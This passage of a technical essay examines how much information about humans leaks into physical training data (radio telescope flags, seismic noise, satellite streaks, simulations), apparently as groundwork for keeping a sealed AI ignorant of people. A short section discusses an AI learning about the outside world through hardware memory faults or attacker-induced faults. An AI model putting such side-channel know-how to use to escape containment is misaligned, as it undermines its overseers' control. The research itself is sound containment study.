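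*GNSS-FM* (2026) applies a similar method to the daily positions of satellite navigation receivers fixed to the ground. Daily positions are too infrequent to show traffic, but they could show land sinking where people have pumped out groundwater. The movement alone would not identify the pumps.

The largest of these models has seven billion parameters, more than twice as many as the biggest AION-1 model in astronomy. *A Seismic Foundation Model for Dense Feature Extraction* (2026) describes how it was trained on 5.34 million unlabelled images of underground rock from more than 500 sets of survey data. The researchers tested whether the model could help to find faults and bodies of salt, classify rock layers and put them in order of age. These tests did not measure whether it also learned to recognise human noise in the images.

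Researchers look inside such networks, but so far mainly for physics. In *Convergent representations of elastic-wave structure emerge across deliberately distinct seismic training routes* (2026), networks trained in different ways represented the movement of seismic waves similarly. In one part of the study, networks used background vibrations from about 41,600 pairs of stations to estimate the speeds of waves with periods of 2 to 50 seconds. These waves have frequencies of 0.5 Hz or less, below the range in which people usually make most of the noise.

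The networks in that study did not receive the distance between the two stations, but they could still get information about it from the recordings. Waves take longer to cover a greater distance, and the position of a signal within each recording showed how long the waves had taken to arrive. Similarly, leaving the date out of a dataset might not hide it from a model if the measurements show something like the season or the height of the Sun.

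### Cities seen from above

People made almost everything visible in a satellite image of a city, so a model can hardly fill gaps in such images without learning what roads, roofs and fields look like. But in a seismic recording, human activity appears as noise. Success at recognising these features in satellite images is therefore poor evidence of whether models trained on data about the sky or underground rock learn to find human traces.

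The best-known model of this kind is Google's AlphaEarth Foundations (Brown, Kazmierski and colleagues, 2025). It describes each 10-metre square of land with 64 numbers, called an embedding, for each year from 2017 to 2024. The team tested these embeddings on 15 mapping tasks, including several that depend on human activity, such as identifying crops, land use and oil palm plantations. On average, the errors were about 24% smaller than with the next best method.

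AlphaEarth learned from physical measurements, but its training also matched places with Wikipedia articles about them and with records of the species found there. Anything it represents about people could therefore have come partly from text that people wrote.

Gong, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Earth Embeddings Reveal Diverse Urban Signals from Space*, compared AlphaEarth with Prithvi and Clay, two models that learned mainly from satellite images. They used each model's embeddings to predict 14 facts about neighbourhoods in six American metropolitan areas. The scores below are R², the share of the variation between neighbourhoods that the predictions explain. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

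| What the researchers predicted | AlphaEarth | Prithvi | Clay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of commuters driving alone | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Share using public transport | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Violent crime rate | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| Household income | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| Share cycling | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.07 |

Obesity rates were also fairly predictable, at 0.69 for AlphaEarth and 0.67 for Prithvi. The embeddings best predicted things closely tied to how a neighbourhood is built. Whether people drive to work depends a lot on housing density, which is visible from above, while cycling depends more on local habits and policy. Wikipedia text might explain some of AlphaEarth's lead, but AlphaEarth also differs from the other models in its design and in the range of instruments it learned from, so the comparison can't show how much the text contributed.

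None of the three models produced an income figure by itself. Gong and colleagues trained a separate prediction program on the embeddings and true income figures for 80% of the neighbourhoods, then tested it on the other 20%. The program learned from official statistics which kinds of buildings go with which incomes. The researchers chose the 20% at random, so many of the test neighbourhoods were probably close to ones used in training. This makes the test easier, because nearby neighbourhoods tend to be similar.

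AlphaEarth did worse when the test areas were less familiar. *AEF-Econ* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 36 Chinese cities, using a mixture of physical and social measures. Its embeddings scored 0.301 in tests across regions and 0.160 in tests across cities of different economic rank. This fits the idea that the link between buildings and social conditions is partly local, although the two studies used different measures and can't be compared directly.

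Hou and colleagues then trained a new model that combined AlphaEarth's embeddings with population counts, night-time lights, street maps and business listings. The scores rose to 0.848 and 0.693. Some of the increase is unsurprising, because a few of the quantities they tested, including population, came from the same sources as the added data. They included these to check whether the new model had kept the information. *Earth AI* (2025) also supplements detailed images with data about people, combining AlphaEarth with a second set of embeddings that describe populations to predict disaster risk and health statistics.

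### Detecting a pattern and representing its cause

If a prediction program can recover income from a model's embeddings, the embeddings contain information related to income. But the model may represent only roofs, gardens and car parks, which the program combines into an estimate. Similarly, if researchers could tell from a seismic model's internal values whether a recording came from a weekday, the model might represent the working week or only how much the ground was shaking.

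A stricter test would be to change a quantity inside a model and see how its predictions change. Suppose a model had been trained on data from seismometers, air samples and magnetometers, and researchers thought one of its internal quantities stood for public holidays. If they were right, increasing that quantity should make the model predict less traffic noise, cleaner air and less magnetic noise from railways at the same time. None of the experiments above did this with a model trained only on physical measurements, so it is still unknown whether such models represent people.

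There is some reason to expect a model trained on data from many instruments to develop a quantity for the level of human activity. Traffic noise, nitrogen dioxide and magnetic disturbance from trains all depend on how active people are, and tracking one shared cause is simpler than learning each pattern separately. A calendar would predict the readings almost as well in an ordinary year, but not in the spring of 2020, when noise and pollution fell together. A model with such a quantity could have used the drop in one instrument's readings to predict the drop in another's.

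Even this would be much less than a model of human behavior. The quantity would fall in a lockdown, a general strike or a heavy snowstorm, and the machine-learning model would not need to represent anyone's decision to stay at home.

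## Can the traces be removed from the data?

Astronomers routinely remove obvious human signals from their data, but faint ones survive, and the removal itself leaves a pattern that partly reflects what people were doing. Human changes to the air and the climate are even harder to remove, because the data contain no unaffected measurement to recover.

### How a flagging program works

Flagging means marking samples as contaminated so that later analysis ignores them. Many radio observatories use a program called AOFlagger. *An interference detection strategy for Apertif based on AOFlagger 3* (Offringa, Adebahr and colleagues, 2023) adapts it for a Dutch telescope. AOFlagger's central method, SumThreshold, comes from *Post-correlation radio frequency interference classification methods* (Offringa, de Bruyn and colleagues, 2010).

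The program works on a grid of measurements, with time along one axis and frequency along the other. Most natural sources vary smoothly across the grid, so the program blurs the grid to estimate the natural background and subtracts that estimate, which should leave only noise and interference. The program then estimates the typical size of the noise, σ, and looks for values too large to be noise.

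A single threshold would work badly. If it were low the program would discard a lot of harmless noise, and if it were high it would miss weak transmissions. But a transmission usually lasts for several samples or covers several neighbouring frequencies. SumThreshold therefore tests single samples against a high threshold, then tests the averages of longer and longer runs against lower ones. For a run of M samples the threshold is

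χ(M) = χ(1)/1.5^(log₂ M)

Suppose χ(1) is 6σ, and eight successive samples at one frequency measure 0.5, 1, 3, 2.5, 3, 3.5, 0.5 and 1, in units of σ.

| Run length | Threshold | Highest average | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 3.5 | nothing flagged |
| 2 | 4 | 3.25 | nothing flagged |
| 4 | 2.67 | 3 | middle four flagged |
| 8 | 1.78 | 0.75 | nothing more flagged |

The last row depends on an extra rule. All eight samples average 1.875, which is above the threshold, so without the rule the program would also flag the four quiet samples at the ends. To prevent this, the program temporarily replaces the samples it has already flagged with the average of the unflagged samples in the run, which is 0.75 here.

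The program tests runs along both axes, usually up to 256 samples long. It then re-estimates the background without the flagged samples, typically three times in all. According to *A LOFAR RFI detection pipeline and its first results* (2010), the sensitivity starts low and rises with each pass, so the first pass catches only the strongest interference, which would otherwise distort the background estimate. Finally, it extends the flags slightly in both directions, because many transmissions fade in and out below the noise.

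In simple simulated data, the 2010 version found 95% of contaminated samples and wrongly flagged about 0.1% of clean ones. Nobody knows exactly which samples in real data are contaminated, but the Dutch telescope's images reached the noise level of the instrument, so flagging is good enough for ordinary images.

Removing human traces can also remove natural signals by mistake. Hydrogen in the Andromeda galaxy emits steadily in a narrow range of frequencies, much as a transmitter does, so AOFlagger flagged it under the standard settings. The team now uses settings that don't flag narrow, steady signals in that range.

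### What slips under the threshold

For a run of 256 samples, the threshold in the example falls to about 0.23σ, so a transmitter that adds a steady 0.1σ would go undetected in every test. If astronomers then averaged 10,000 samples to find a faint natural signal, the noise would shrink to 0.01σ, but the interference would stay at 0.1σ, ten times the noise.

The search for hydrogen from the early universe is especially vulnerable to radio interference. *Quantifying Excess Power from Radio Frequency Interference in Epoch of Reionization Measurements* (Wilensky, Barry and colleagues, 2020) sets the limit on interference in the final average at a thousandth of a jansky, assuming a fairly strong hydrogen signal. A weaker signal would require a stricter limit. Natural radio sources are 10,000 to 100,000 times brighter than the hydrogen, but astronomers can separate them because their brightness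 changes smoothly with frequency. Television channels have sharp edges in frequency, which resemble the fine variation that astronomers expect from the hydrogen.

In *Evidence of Ultra-faint Radio Frequency Interference* (2023), Wilensky, Morales and colleagues tested whether such interference survives flagging in data from the Murchison Widefield Array. They reasoned that an observation in which a flagging program finds interference probably contains more just below the program's threshold. They removed the flagged samples from such observations and compared the remaining data with observations of the same part of the sky in which the program had found nothing. Clear excess power appeared in 32 of the 80 averages from observations with flagged samples removed, and in 14 of the 80 from observations where the program had found nothing.

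The excess was easiest to see in averages of less than an hour and did not always appear in the longest ones. Faint interference may therefore partly cancel out over time, which would help the hydrogen search, or other errors may hide it. The team also describes interference it calls "unexcisable", which it hasn't found but can't rule out. This interference would show up only after averaging a large part of the data, so removing it would mean throwing away much of the experiment.

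Aircraft and satellites are hard to flag because they move. Radio arrays combine the signals from pairs of antennas, and *Improved Modeling for Moving Sources of Radio Frequency Interference* (Ducharme, Pober and Wilensky, 2026) shows that a moving source can appear bright in some pairs and almost vanish in others. In one modeled case, the brightness differed by a factor of about 750. A program that checks each pair separately will miss the source in the faint pairs. The missed interference still matters because interference is often at least 100,000 times brighter than the hydrogen signal.

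Astronomers can sometimes recognise the remaining traces by where they fall in the data. *Improved upper limits on the 21-cm signal power spectrum* (2025), based on observations with the French array NenuFAR, reports excess noise concentrated in one narrow strip of the measurements. Discarding the strip reduced the excess power at large angular scales more than tenfold.

### Masking satellite streaks

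In images, the usual way to find a streak is the Hough transform. Any straight line in an image satisfies

r = x cos θ + y sin θ

where θ sets its direction and r is its distance from the origin. The program lets every bright pixel vote for all the lines that could pass through it. Stars scatter their votes among many lines, while the pixels of a streak all vote for the same one.

In *Identifying and Measuring Satellite Streaks in DECam Images*, Serrano Mendoza, Rawls and Plazas Malagón (2026) used this method on archived images from a telescope in Chile. They measured nine streaks and matched them to the predicted orbits of objects including Starlink satellites, a navigation satellite and part of a rocket. They detected some faint streaks only after adjusting the settings by hand, and short glints are even harder to detect.

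Rubin Observatory uses a mask to mark the pixels of each streak it detects, and leaves those pixels out when it combines many exposures into one deep image. But it keeps the original pixels, and its guide for scientists states that "No pixels are redacted". Training data made from single exposures would therefore contain the streaks, and the masks, if included, would label the detected ones. The deep images should contain far fewer streaks. *Rubin Observatory and Satellite Constellations* (Rawls, 2025), a set of slides, shows one faint streak that the software detected and a slightly fainter one that it missed. The observatory still lists the effect of such undetected streaks as something to measure.

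Some press reports have said that US authorities delay or screen Rubin's data to protect classified satellites. The observatory's guide, last updated in March 2026, says that it withholds alerts at the positions of known satellites, but doesn't mention classified satellites or a security delay. Its statement about pixels is evidence that the images aren't edited, but the guide doesn't settle whether the reports are right. Screening might not hide a satellite for long anyway. If an image released later showed a flash that had triggered no alert, and no catalogued satellite had been there, the missing alert would suggest that a classified satellite had been screened out.

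Rubin is also considering steering the telescope away from satellites. This would reduce the number of streaks, but the record of where the telescope pointed would then partly reflect the satellites' orbits.

### The timetable in the mask

A mask shows when and at what frequencies a program found interference, which can be enough to reveal human habits. Sihlangu, Oozeer and Bassett (2020), in *Multidimensional RFI Framework for Characterising Radio Astronomy Observatories*, studied the flags from about 1,500 hours of observations with MeerKAT, a radio array in South Africa. The flagged share rose at 7:00 local time, then dropped at noon and again at 16:00. The researchers connect these times with the start of activity nearby, lunch and the end of the working day, though they claim only a correlation. The share varied by only 4% at most between hours, around an average of 23%.

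Small differences are enough if there are many samples. Suppose the chance of a flag is 25% by day and 21% at night. One sample then gives less than 0.002 bits of information about whether it is day or night, but a few thousand independent samples would almost always be enough to tell. Neighbouring samples in a real mask are far from independent, so it would take more, but a large array produces millions.

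Other masks and interference records show similar patterns:

- At MeerKAT, the flagged share was 300% higher in November than in June, according to *Nature and Evolution of UHF and L-band Radio Frequency Interference* (2022). The rise coincided with engineering work on the site.
- At FAST, a giant dish in China, short bursts of interference became more common between 7:00 and 8:00 on one morning in 2017. *Categorize Radio Interference using component and temporal analysis* (2022) suggests construction work as a possible cause.

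The pattern isn't universal. *The LOFAR radio environment* (2012) found no clear difference between day and night in the interference detected by LOFAR, an array centred in the Netherlands.

*Survey and Monitoring of ASKAP's RFI Environment and Trends I* (Lourenço, Chippendale and colleagues, 2023) used the flags stored with the ASKAP telescope's data to monitor interference. Some flagged channels matched the frequencies of two mobile phone masts, 267 and 357 km away. Flagging in the phone bands also increased from year to year, but separate monitoring equipment showed no such increase. Flags depend on the software that creates them as well as on the transmitters, so the software may have become better at finding the signals.

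ASKAP's flags may contain a trace of the pandemic. In one aircraft navigation band, the telescope flagged less data in 2019 and 2020 than in later years. The team considers this consistent with travel restrictions, but the evidence is weak because there were no such restrictions in 2019.

Weather data recorded the same event more directly. Airliners measure temperature and wind as they fly, and forecasters use their reports. When airlines cancelled most of their flights in spring 2020, the number of reports fell steeply. Each remaining report described only the air, so correcting its temperature reading would not hide the drop. Someone would have to discard reports from ordinary months until they were as sparse as those from April 2020.

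### Deleting the mask or filling the gaps

Deleting flagged samples leaves gaps in the data. Observatories often average about a hundred samples into one after flagging, which closes most of these gaps, but a faint imprint can remain. *The impact of interference excision on 21-cm Epoch of Reionization power spectrum* (Offringa, Mertens and Koopmans, 2019) demonstrated this by applying the flags from a real 14-hour LOFAR observation to simulated data that contained no interference.

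The program had flagged only 1.12% of the samples. But the natural signal changes slightly within each block of samples, so leaving out a flagged sample shifts the block's average. The shifts differed between frequencies, creating ripples that could be stronger than the early-universe hydrogen signal and didn't substantially average out over time. Better ways of averaging and weighting the data reduced the ripples' power about a thousandfold, enough for the hydrogen search. The study didn't address whether a model could still detect the remaining ripples.

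Astronomers can also fill each gap with an estimate based on the surrounding data. Several studies have tested this for HERA, a South African array also looking for the hydrogen. The filled values contain none of the hydrogen signal. *Validation of the HERA Phase I Epoch of Reionization* (2021) found that wide gaps near the middle of the frequency range severely limit what astronomers can recover. In *Characterization Of Inpaint Residuals In Interferometric Measurements of the Epoch Of Reionization* (2022), the errors grew rapidly with the first few flagged regions. *Impacts and Statistical Mitigation of Missing Data on the 21cm Power Spectrum* (2024) calculates how filling changes the uncertainty of the final result, which lets astronomers account for the change but doesn't restore the lost measurements.

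Filling also hides the gaps poorly. The filled values reproduce the sky's signal without the random noise, so a filled patch would probably look too smooth. A model trained to predict hidden parts of the data would make unusually small errors on these patches, and could learn where they tend to occur. Adding artificial noise of the right strength would hide them better.

Flagging more data might be simpler. If MeerKAT's operators flagged extra samples at random in the quieter hours until every hour had the same share flagged, the daily timetable would disappear from that average, and at most about 4% of the data would be lost. But this works only for patterns that someone has thought of. The weekly cycle, the flight paths and the building work would each need similar treatment, and the data loss would grow quickly as these were combined.

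### Changes that nobody can simply subtract

Flagging works for transmissions because the samples before and after them are still usable. But every recent air sample contains fossil carbon, so flagging them all would delete the modern record.

The alternative is to estimate how much people changed each measurement and subtract that amount. This requires a record of what people burned and a model of how the planet responded, and both contain errors. The model's errors can be large, as they are for carbon-14 when the simple dilution formula is used, because it ignores the exchange of carbon with plants and the sea. If the simulation by Graven and colleagues is right, correcting the record with this formula would raise Delta-14C by about 160 parts per thousand too much by 2015. The corrected record would then rise as people burned more fuel, so it would still contain the history of fuel use,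 with the sign reversed.

A better model would leave a smaller error, but nobody can check the result because there are no measurements from a twentieth century without people. Warming raises the same problem, and it also varies from place to place. Subtracting the global average leaves a regional pattern, which the networks trained by Barnes and colleagues could still use to order the years. Removing that pattern too would require a model of how greenhouse gases and pollution affected each region, and of how the climate would have varied on its own.

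### The price of cleaner data

Astronomers already lose a lot of data to interference. The Dutch telescope lost an average of 11.1% of its samples in 304 observations. In one difficult observation, the program AOFlagger removed 49% of the samples. Making it three times less sensitive reduced the loss to 33%, but left interference that was visible to the eye.

The hydrogen search lost much more of its data. Wilensky's team had 39.98 hours of data with good atmospheric conditions and kept only 14.68 after discarding observations with signs of interference. Their upper limit on the hydrogen signal was still more than a thousand times the strength assumed in the 2020 calculation, though interference was only one of the reasons it was so high.

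Removing interference can distort a result more than leaving it in. Ducharme and colleagues added simulated interference to clean observations from the Murchison array and compared several ways of flagging it. When they added a single 1,000 Jy event, every method made the result worse than not flagging at all. At 10,000 Jy, flagging was clearly better. The most reliable approach for bright or frequent interference was to discard all frequencies at the affected moments, but no method fully reproduced the clean-data result. Other telescopes may fare better, because the array they studied has many antenna pairs that measure the same thing, which makes it unusually sensitive to missing samples.

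An astronomer can stop flagging when it starts to do more harm than the interference. Someone who wanted to minimize the information about people in the data would have to continue past that point, and might need different methods. Discarding all frequencies at the affected moments suits the hydrogen search, but the gaps still show when the interference occurred. Discarding a frequency band at all times hides the timing of everything in it, and reveals only that somebody uses the band. Lourenço and colleagues report that ASKAP already does this with 144 MHz of spectrum that navigation satellites occupy. The telescope loses 3% of its data to interference in the bands it normally uses, but 15% when the discarded band is included.

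Switching transmitters off would avoid this trade-off. Astrobites' *Nearly 1 in 3 Starlink satellites detected within the SKA-Low frequency band* mentions a 2024 agreement under which Starlink satellites temporarily stop transmitting to the ground while they are in the part of the sky a US national observatory is observing. But the agreement applies to deliberate transmissions. Neither an agreement of this kind nor giving up a few bands would remove the satellites' unintended emission, because it covers too many frequencies.

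## Is there any physical data without people in it?

Physical data probably always has people in it, because someone chose what to measure or simulate. People also get into data by adding a signal or by changing the thing an instrument measures, but some data nearly avoids both. The best candidates come from very old ice and rock, instruments on other worlds, the far side of the Moon, shielded underground detectors and computer simulations.

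### Ice and rock from before people

The deepest Antarctic ice cores contain snow that fell about 800,000 years ago, before our species existed, and most rock is far older. The air bubbles in that ice hold no carbon from burned fuel and no fallout from bomb tests.

People can contaminate the samples later, though. Drilling teams often fill the hole with a kerosene-like fluid to keep it open, and the drill can leave more lead on the outside of a core than the ice inside contains. Laboratories therefore remove the outer layer and measure the middle.

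The choice of where to drill and how closely to sample also leaves a trace. Researchers take more samples where they expect the climate to have changed quickly, so the spacing of the numbers partly reflects their interests. The dates also follow a human convention, since geologists count years "before present" and define the present as 1950. Anyone preparing training data could remove these particular traces by resampling the record at even intervals and renumbering the years.

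A bigger problem is that there is so little data. The standard record of carbon dioxide over those 800,000 years has only about 2,000 measurements. A seismometer that takes 100 readings a second produces that many in 20 seconds.

### Landers on the Moon and Mars

Instruments on other worlds are far from traffic and power lines, but the spacecraft that delivers them also makes noise. In December 1972 the Apollo 17 astronauts left the lower half of their lander on the Moon, a few hundred metres from a group of seismometers. Leonard David's *Seismogram Signals* reports that four seismometers recorded thousands of signals over eight months in 1976 and 1977.

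The Moon's surface reaches about 120 °C by day and −130 °C at night, and it cracks and shifts as the temperature changes. This causes small tremors called thermal moonquakes. Caltech's *The Lunar Alarm Clock* describes how a team led by Francesco Civilini reanalysed the Apollo 17 recordings and found a second kind of tremor, caused by the abandoned lander creaking as the Sun warmed it. These tremors occurred every five to six minutes for five to seven hours each lunar morning. According to the study's abstract, in Boing Boing's *NASA's abandoned lunar lander is causing moonquakes*, the lander also creaked at sunset.

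The timing alone could not identify the lander, since natural moonquakes follow the Sun too. The lander's tremors did start more sharply, but the best evidence was their direction. If two seismometers are a distance d apart, a wave reaches one later than the other by

t = (d cos φ)/v

where v is the wave's speed and φ is the angle between its path and the line joining the seismometers. The team's program adjusted its estimate of the direction until the predicted delays matched the recorded ones, and the sharp tremors turned out to come from the lander. A model trained on this record could learn that something nearby cracks at regular intervals after sunrise. That reveals very little about people, who had left almost four years before these recordings began.

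NASA's InSight lander, which recorded marsquakes from 2019 to 2022, placed its seismometer on the ground under a wind shield. The seismometer still picked up the lander shaking in the wind, and its own electronics added a faint tick every second. It also recorded the lander's robotic arm moving and a heat probe hammering itself into the soil. The arm and probe signals are more informative about people than the wind noise because engineers on Earth commanded those movements, and the timing could reflect their schedule.

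More such records are expected. Montési (2024), in *New Moonquakes from Old Data*, lists several planned lunar missions with seismometers, including one for the far side and two from China. Many of them are due to launch in 2026.

### The far side of the Moon

The same side of the Moon always faces the Earth, so from most of the far side the Earth is never above the horizon. Radio waves can't get through nearly 3,500 km of rock, but some bend around the edge. For a smooth, electrically conducting ball, the power that reaches a point at an angle θ beyond the edge, in radians, is roughly

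P ≈ P₀ e^(−1.76 θ (πR/λ)^(1/3))

where P₀ is the power without the Moon in the way, R is the Moon's radius (1,737 km) and λ is the wavelength. The real Moon is rough and conducts poorly, so the formula gives only a general idea. Ten degrees beyond the edge, it predicts that a signal at 1 MHz would be about 3,000 times weaker and one at 30 MHz about 80 billion times weaker. Long waves bend further, so the lowest frequencies need a site nearer the middle of the far side.

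The Earth's FM stations would have a combined calculated strength of around 200 million janskys at the near side of the Moon. Ten degrees past the edge of the near side, the same formula gives only about a hundred-millionth of a jansky, far too little to disturb the search for hydrogen from the early universe. In the 1970s NASA's RAE-2 satellite confirmed from lunar orbit that radio noise drops sharply when the Moon hides the Earth. Natural noise from the galaxy masked any remaining noise from the Earth, so the satellite could only set a lower limit on how much the Moon blocks.

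A spacecraft above the Moon's far side is a much greater threat to radio telescopes there than the Earth is, because the Moon doesn't block its signals. A one-watt transmitter 100 km up, with its power spread over 200 kHz, would have a flux density of about 4 billion Jy, some 20 times brighter than all the Earth's FM stations combined as seen from the near side. A far-side telescope also needs a spacecraft to relay its data to Earth. Relay satellites normally transmit at much higher frequencies than these telescopes observe, so the main worry is leakage from their electronics, as with Starlink.

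Lunar traffic is likely to grow. NASA wants a long-term presence on the Moon, and *NASA outlines nearly $1 billion investment into initial Moon Base missions* (Spaceflight Now, 2026) describes the agency's first steps towards one. *Private Blue Ghost moon lander passes critical review ahead of 2029 launch* (Dinner, 2026) reports that Firefly is preparing a lander for the lunar south pole. The pole is on the boundary between the Moon's near and far sides, and a satellite that passes over both poles spends about half of each orbit above the far side.

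There is still very little radio data from the far side of the Moon. China's Chang'e 4, which landed there in 2019, carried a radio receiver, but noise from the lander itself contaminated the readings. NASA and the US Department of Energy designed a small telescope called LuSEE-Night to avoid this problem. It would observe from about 0.1 to 50 MHz through the two-week lunar night, with its lander switched off. As of 2025, another Firefly lander was due to take it to the far side in late 2026.

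### Steel and lead for quiet detectors

Some physics experiments look for events so rare that a few radioactive atoms in the equipment could ruin the results. Steel made after 1945 can contain such atoms, because steelmakers blow air or oxygen through molten iron, and after the first nuclear explosions this brought in radioactive particles such as cobalt-60. Physicists therefore looked for older steel, often from sunken ships. One source was the roughly 50 ships that the German navy deliberately sank at Scapa Flow, in Scotland, after the First World War.

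Fallout is now a much smaller problem. At its peak, it added about 0.11 millisieverts a year to the average person's natural radiation dose of 2.40, but by 2008 it added only 0.005. Modern steel is clean enough for most uses, although it can still pick up cobalt-60, which some steelworks use to monitor wear in their equipment, and thorium from welding rods. Even the old steel isn't clean enough for the most sensitive detectors, so physicists build parts of them from very pure copper.

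Old lead is useful for a reason unrelated to bombs. Lead ore contains traces of uranium, whose decay constantly produces radioactive lead-210. Smelting removes the uranium but not the lead-210, which is chemically the same as ordinary lead. After that, half of the remaining lead-210 decays every 22 years, so about 4% is left after a century and practically none is left in Roman lead. The dark matter experiment XENON100 and the neutrino experiment CUORE used Roman lead for shielding.

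Even shielding made of perfectly pure metal would not keep human traces out of the data. Antineutrinos from reactors pass through any shield, so the KamLAND detector recorded Japan's nuclear shutdown. Physicists also bring radioactive sources close to detectors to calibrate them, and they stop the equipment for repairs, so a full record partly reflects their working schedule. Deleting the calibration runs would still leave gaps. Successful shielding also leaves very little data to learn from, because few events get through.

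### Simulated physics

A simulation calculates how a physical system would behave, so it has no sensor that could pick up a stray signal. *The Well* (Ohana, McCabe et al., 2024) collects 15 terabytes of simulations in 16 datasets, including simulations of exploding stars, sound waves and mixing fluids. Its documentation states that the data do not relate to people.

This is nearly true, but one dataset starts from real weather. It models the atmosphere as a thin layer of fluid on a globe with the Earth's mountains, and takes its initial winds and heights from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather. The simulation runs for half a model year before recording starts, which should erase most of the original weather patterns. The layer's average height might survive, because only a term that imitates sunlight changes it. In the real atmosphere, the level used for those heights rises about 20 metres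 with one degree of warming, so the dataset could contain a faint trace of climate change, though the seasons would make it hard to find. The mountains are far more obvious, and they fail davidad's test because a different universe would not contain the same ones.

The other datasets contain the choices of the specialists whom Ohana and colleagues asked to simulate "a sensible range" of conditions. One dataset follows two chemicals that react and spread out to form patterns. Two settings control the patterns, and the researchers chose six pairs of values that produce visibly different results, which they named gliders, bubbles, maze, worms, spirals and spots. If each setting could have been anything from 0.001 to 0.100, in steps of 0.001, there would be 10,000 possible pairs, and knowing which six they chose would give about 70 bits of information, some of it about what they found interesting.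 In a set of gas simulations, one of the chosen values is 1.4, which describes ordinary air.

Random settings reveal less about people. For some of the sound simulations, a program placed between 1 and 15 ellipses in the path of the waves, with random sizes, angles and densities. People still chose the equations, the use of ellipses and the limits of each range, but not the individual scenes. In another version, the sound travels through random mazes, although the idea of a maze may be human. A third dataset contains an infinite staircase, but its steps have no size in metres, so nobody could use them to work out the length of a human leg.

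The format of the numbers also reveals a little about their origin. Every value in The Well is a standard 32-bit number, and readers of *Side-channels* pointed out that each detail of such a format narrows down what kind of computer produced it. One reply estimated that at least 10% of alien computers would share one of these details, a special way of storing very small numbers. If so, that detail gives at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits of information about who built the computer.

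Readers also worried that an AI could learn about the outside world from faults in the computer running it. davidad replied that memory chips in large computers have between 0.2 and 20 faults per billion device-hours, and that training GPT-3, a 2020 language model, took one to three million device-hours. That gives at most 0.06 faults over the training run, and those would be essentially random. Faults that an attacker causes deliberately are harder to rule out, and the discussion did not settle how well a sealed system would prevent them.

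### What models learn from simulations

Simulated data is already good enough to train useful models. *Walrus* (McCabe, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues, 2025) describes a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 19 simulated datasets, mostly from The Well. The model learned by predicting the next moment of each simulation from the previous few. After further training on new tasks, its average error when predicting one step ahead was 63.6% lower than that of earlier models. It still made physical mistakes, such as misestimating how much heavy material forms when neutron stars merge.

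The data for Walrus includes the simulated weather with the Earth's mountains. It also includes some simulated flows around obstacles from a collection called FlowBench. According to *Geometry Matters* (2025), FlowBench uses two groups of smooth, mathematically generated shapes and a third group taken from a set of pictures. *SkelNetOn 2019* (Demir, Hahn and colleagues, 2019) describes those pictures as 1,725 silhouettes in 90 categories, some natural and some of man-made objects. Fluid flows around an obstacle, so a model could learn the outlines of human tools from the flow alone. McCabe and colleagues used only one of the mathematical groups for the initial training, so that stage did not include the silhouettes.

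*Towards a Physics Foundation Model* (2025) presents a model that learned from 1.8 terabytes of simulations and made plausible predictions about kinds of systems it had never seen. *PhysiX* (2025) reports that a model of physical simulations benefited from earlier training on natural video. Such video could also bring back much of the information about people that simulations leave out.

### Clean data and useful data

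The table ranks the candidates from most to least clean. The order of the last four is debatable because it depends on how carefully people handle the instruments and samples.

| Data | What remains of people | Value for training |
|---|---|---|
| Simulations with random settings | equations, ranges, number format | unlimited, but only known physics |
| Simulations with chosen settings | the same, plus each chosen value | many terabytes, but only known physics |
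| Ice and rock from before people | contamination, choice of samples | real history, but few measurements |
| Far-side radio data | spacecraft noise, choice of site | real sky, but very little data so far |
| Shielded detectors | reactor antineutrinos, work schedules | real particles, but few events |
| Moon and Mars seismometers | lander noise, engineers' commands | real quakes, but short records |

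Simulations are the cleanest and most plentiful source of physical data, but they can't reveal anything that their equations leave out. A model trained only on simulated fluids would not discover a new particle or learn how a real protein folds. A developer who wanted a model to make such discoveries would have to add real measurements.

One compromise is to train mainly on simulations and add a small amount of real data at the end. *Emergent Transfer of a Physics Foundation Model from Simulation to Laboratory Turbulence* (2026) tested this with a version of Walrus whose training data had no examples of a heavy fluid sinking into a lighter one. The study adapted the model with small sets of simulations or experiments, then tested it on new examples. One possible drawback is forgetting, and *Frozen in Time* (2026) examines what a physics model loses when it moves from simulated to real data.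 But people could inspect a small set of laboratory recordings for human traces much more thoroughly than a whole observatory's archive.

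## How much about people could an AI learn from physical data?

An AI trained on real measurements will probably pick up some of the human traces in them. Whether this matters for safety depends on what the traces reveal. For example, an AI could learn that something nearby is noisier on weekdays without learning how to deceive an engineer.

### From an odd signal to a state of mind

The table lists five things an AI might learn, starting with the least revealing.

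| What an AI might learn | Example in physical data | What the example leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Something other than nature is at work | fossil carbon building up in the air | whether anyone burned it on purpose |
| When it is active | perytons during office hours | what happens in an office |
| What technology it uses | the 22-second cycle of a microwave oven | what the oven is for |
| What customs it follows | nitrogen dioxide falling on a day of rest | why people rest on that day |
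| How individuals think | speech in a raw recording of an FM station | little, for a listener who knows the language |

Nearly every human trace in astronomy and geophysics archives belongs in the first four rows. For example, seismometers recorded how the 2020 lockdowns changed when and where people made noise, but not what people thought of the rules.

Moving down the table usually takes more outside knowledge, such as the familiarity with kitchens that helped astronomers explain the perytons.

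### What a weekend is worth in bits

Training can strongly reward a model for learning a human pattern that reveals very little about people. Suppose the daytime noise at a seismometer is 3 dB lower at weekends, and everything else that affects it, such as wind, makes it vary with a standard deviation of 2 dB. A model that doesn't know the day of the week has to make the same prediction for every hour. If that prediction is a bell curve, or Gaussian, its variance has to cover both kinds of variation. The ordinary kind contributes 2² = 4, and the difference between weekdays and weekends contributes

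3² × (5/7) × (2/7) ≈ 1.84

because five days in seven are weekdays. The total is 5.84. A model that knows the day can use a bell curve with the right average for that day and a variance of only 4. The log loss of a well-fitted bell curve rises by half a bit each time its variance doubles, so knowing the day saves

½ log₂(5.84/4) ≈ 0.27 bits an hour

With 12 daytime hours a day, this comes to about 1,200 bits a year.

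These numbers are only illustrative, and the yearly total assumes that the hours are independent. A quiet morning usually means a quiet afternoon, so the calendar adds less to a prediction that already uses the morning's noise. The 0.27-bit figure also comes from a comparison with a single fixed bell curve. A mixture of two curves, one for each kind of day, would predict the noise slightly better than the single curve even without the calendar, so the mutual information is a little under 0.27 bits.

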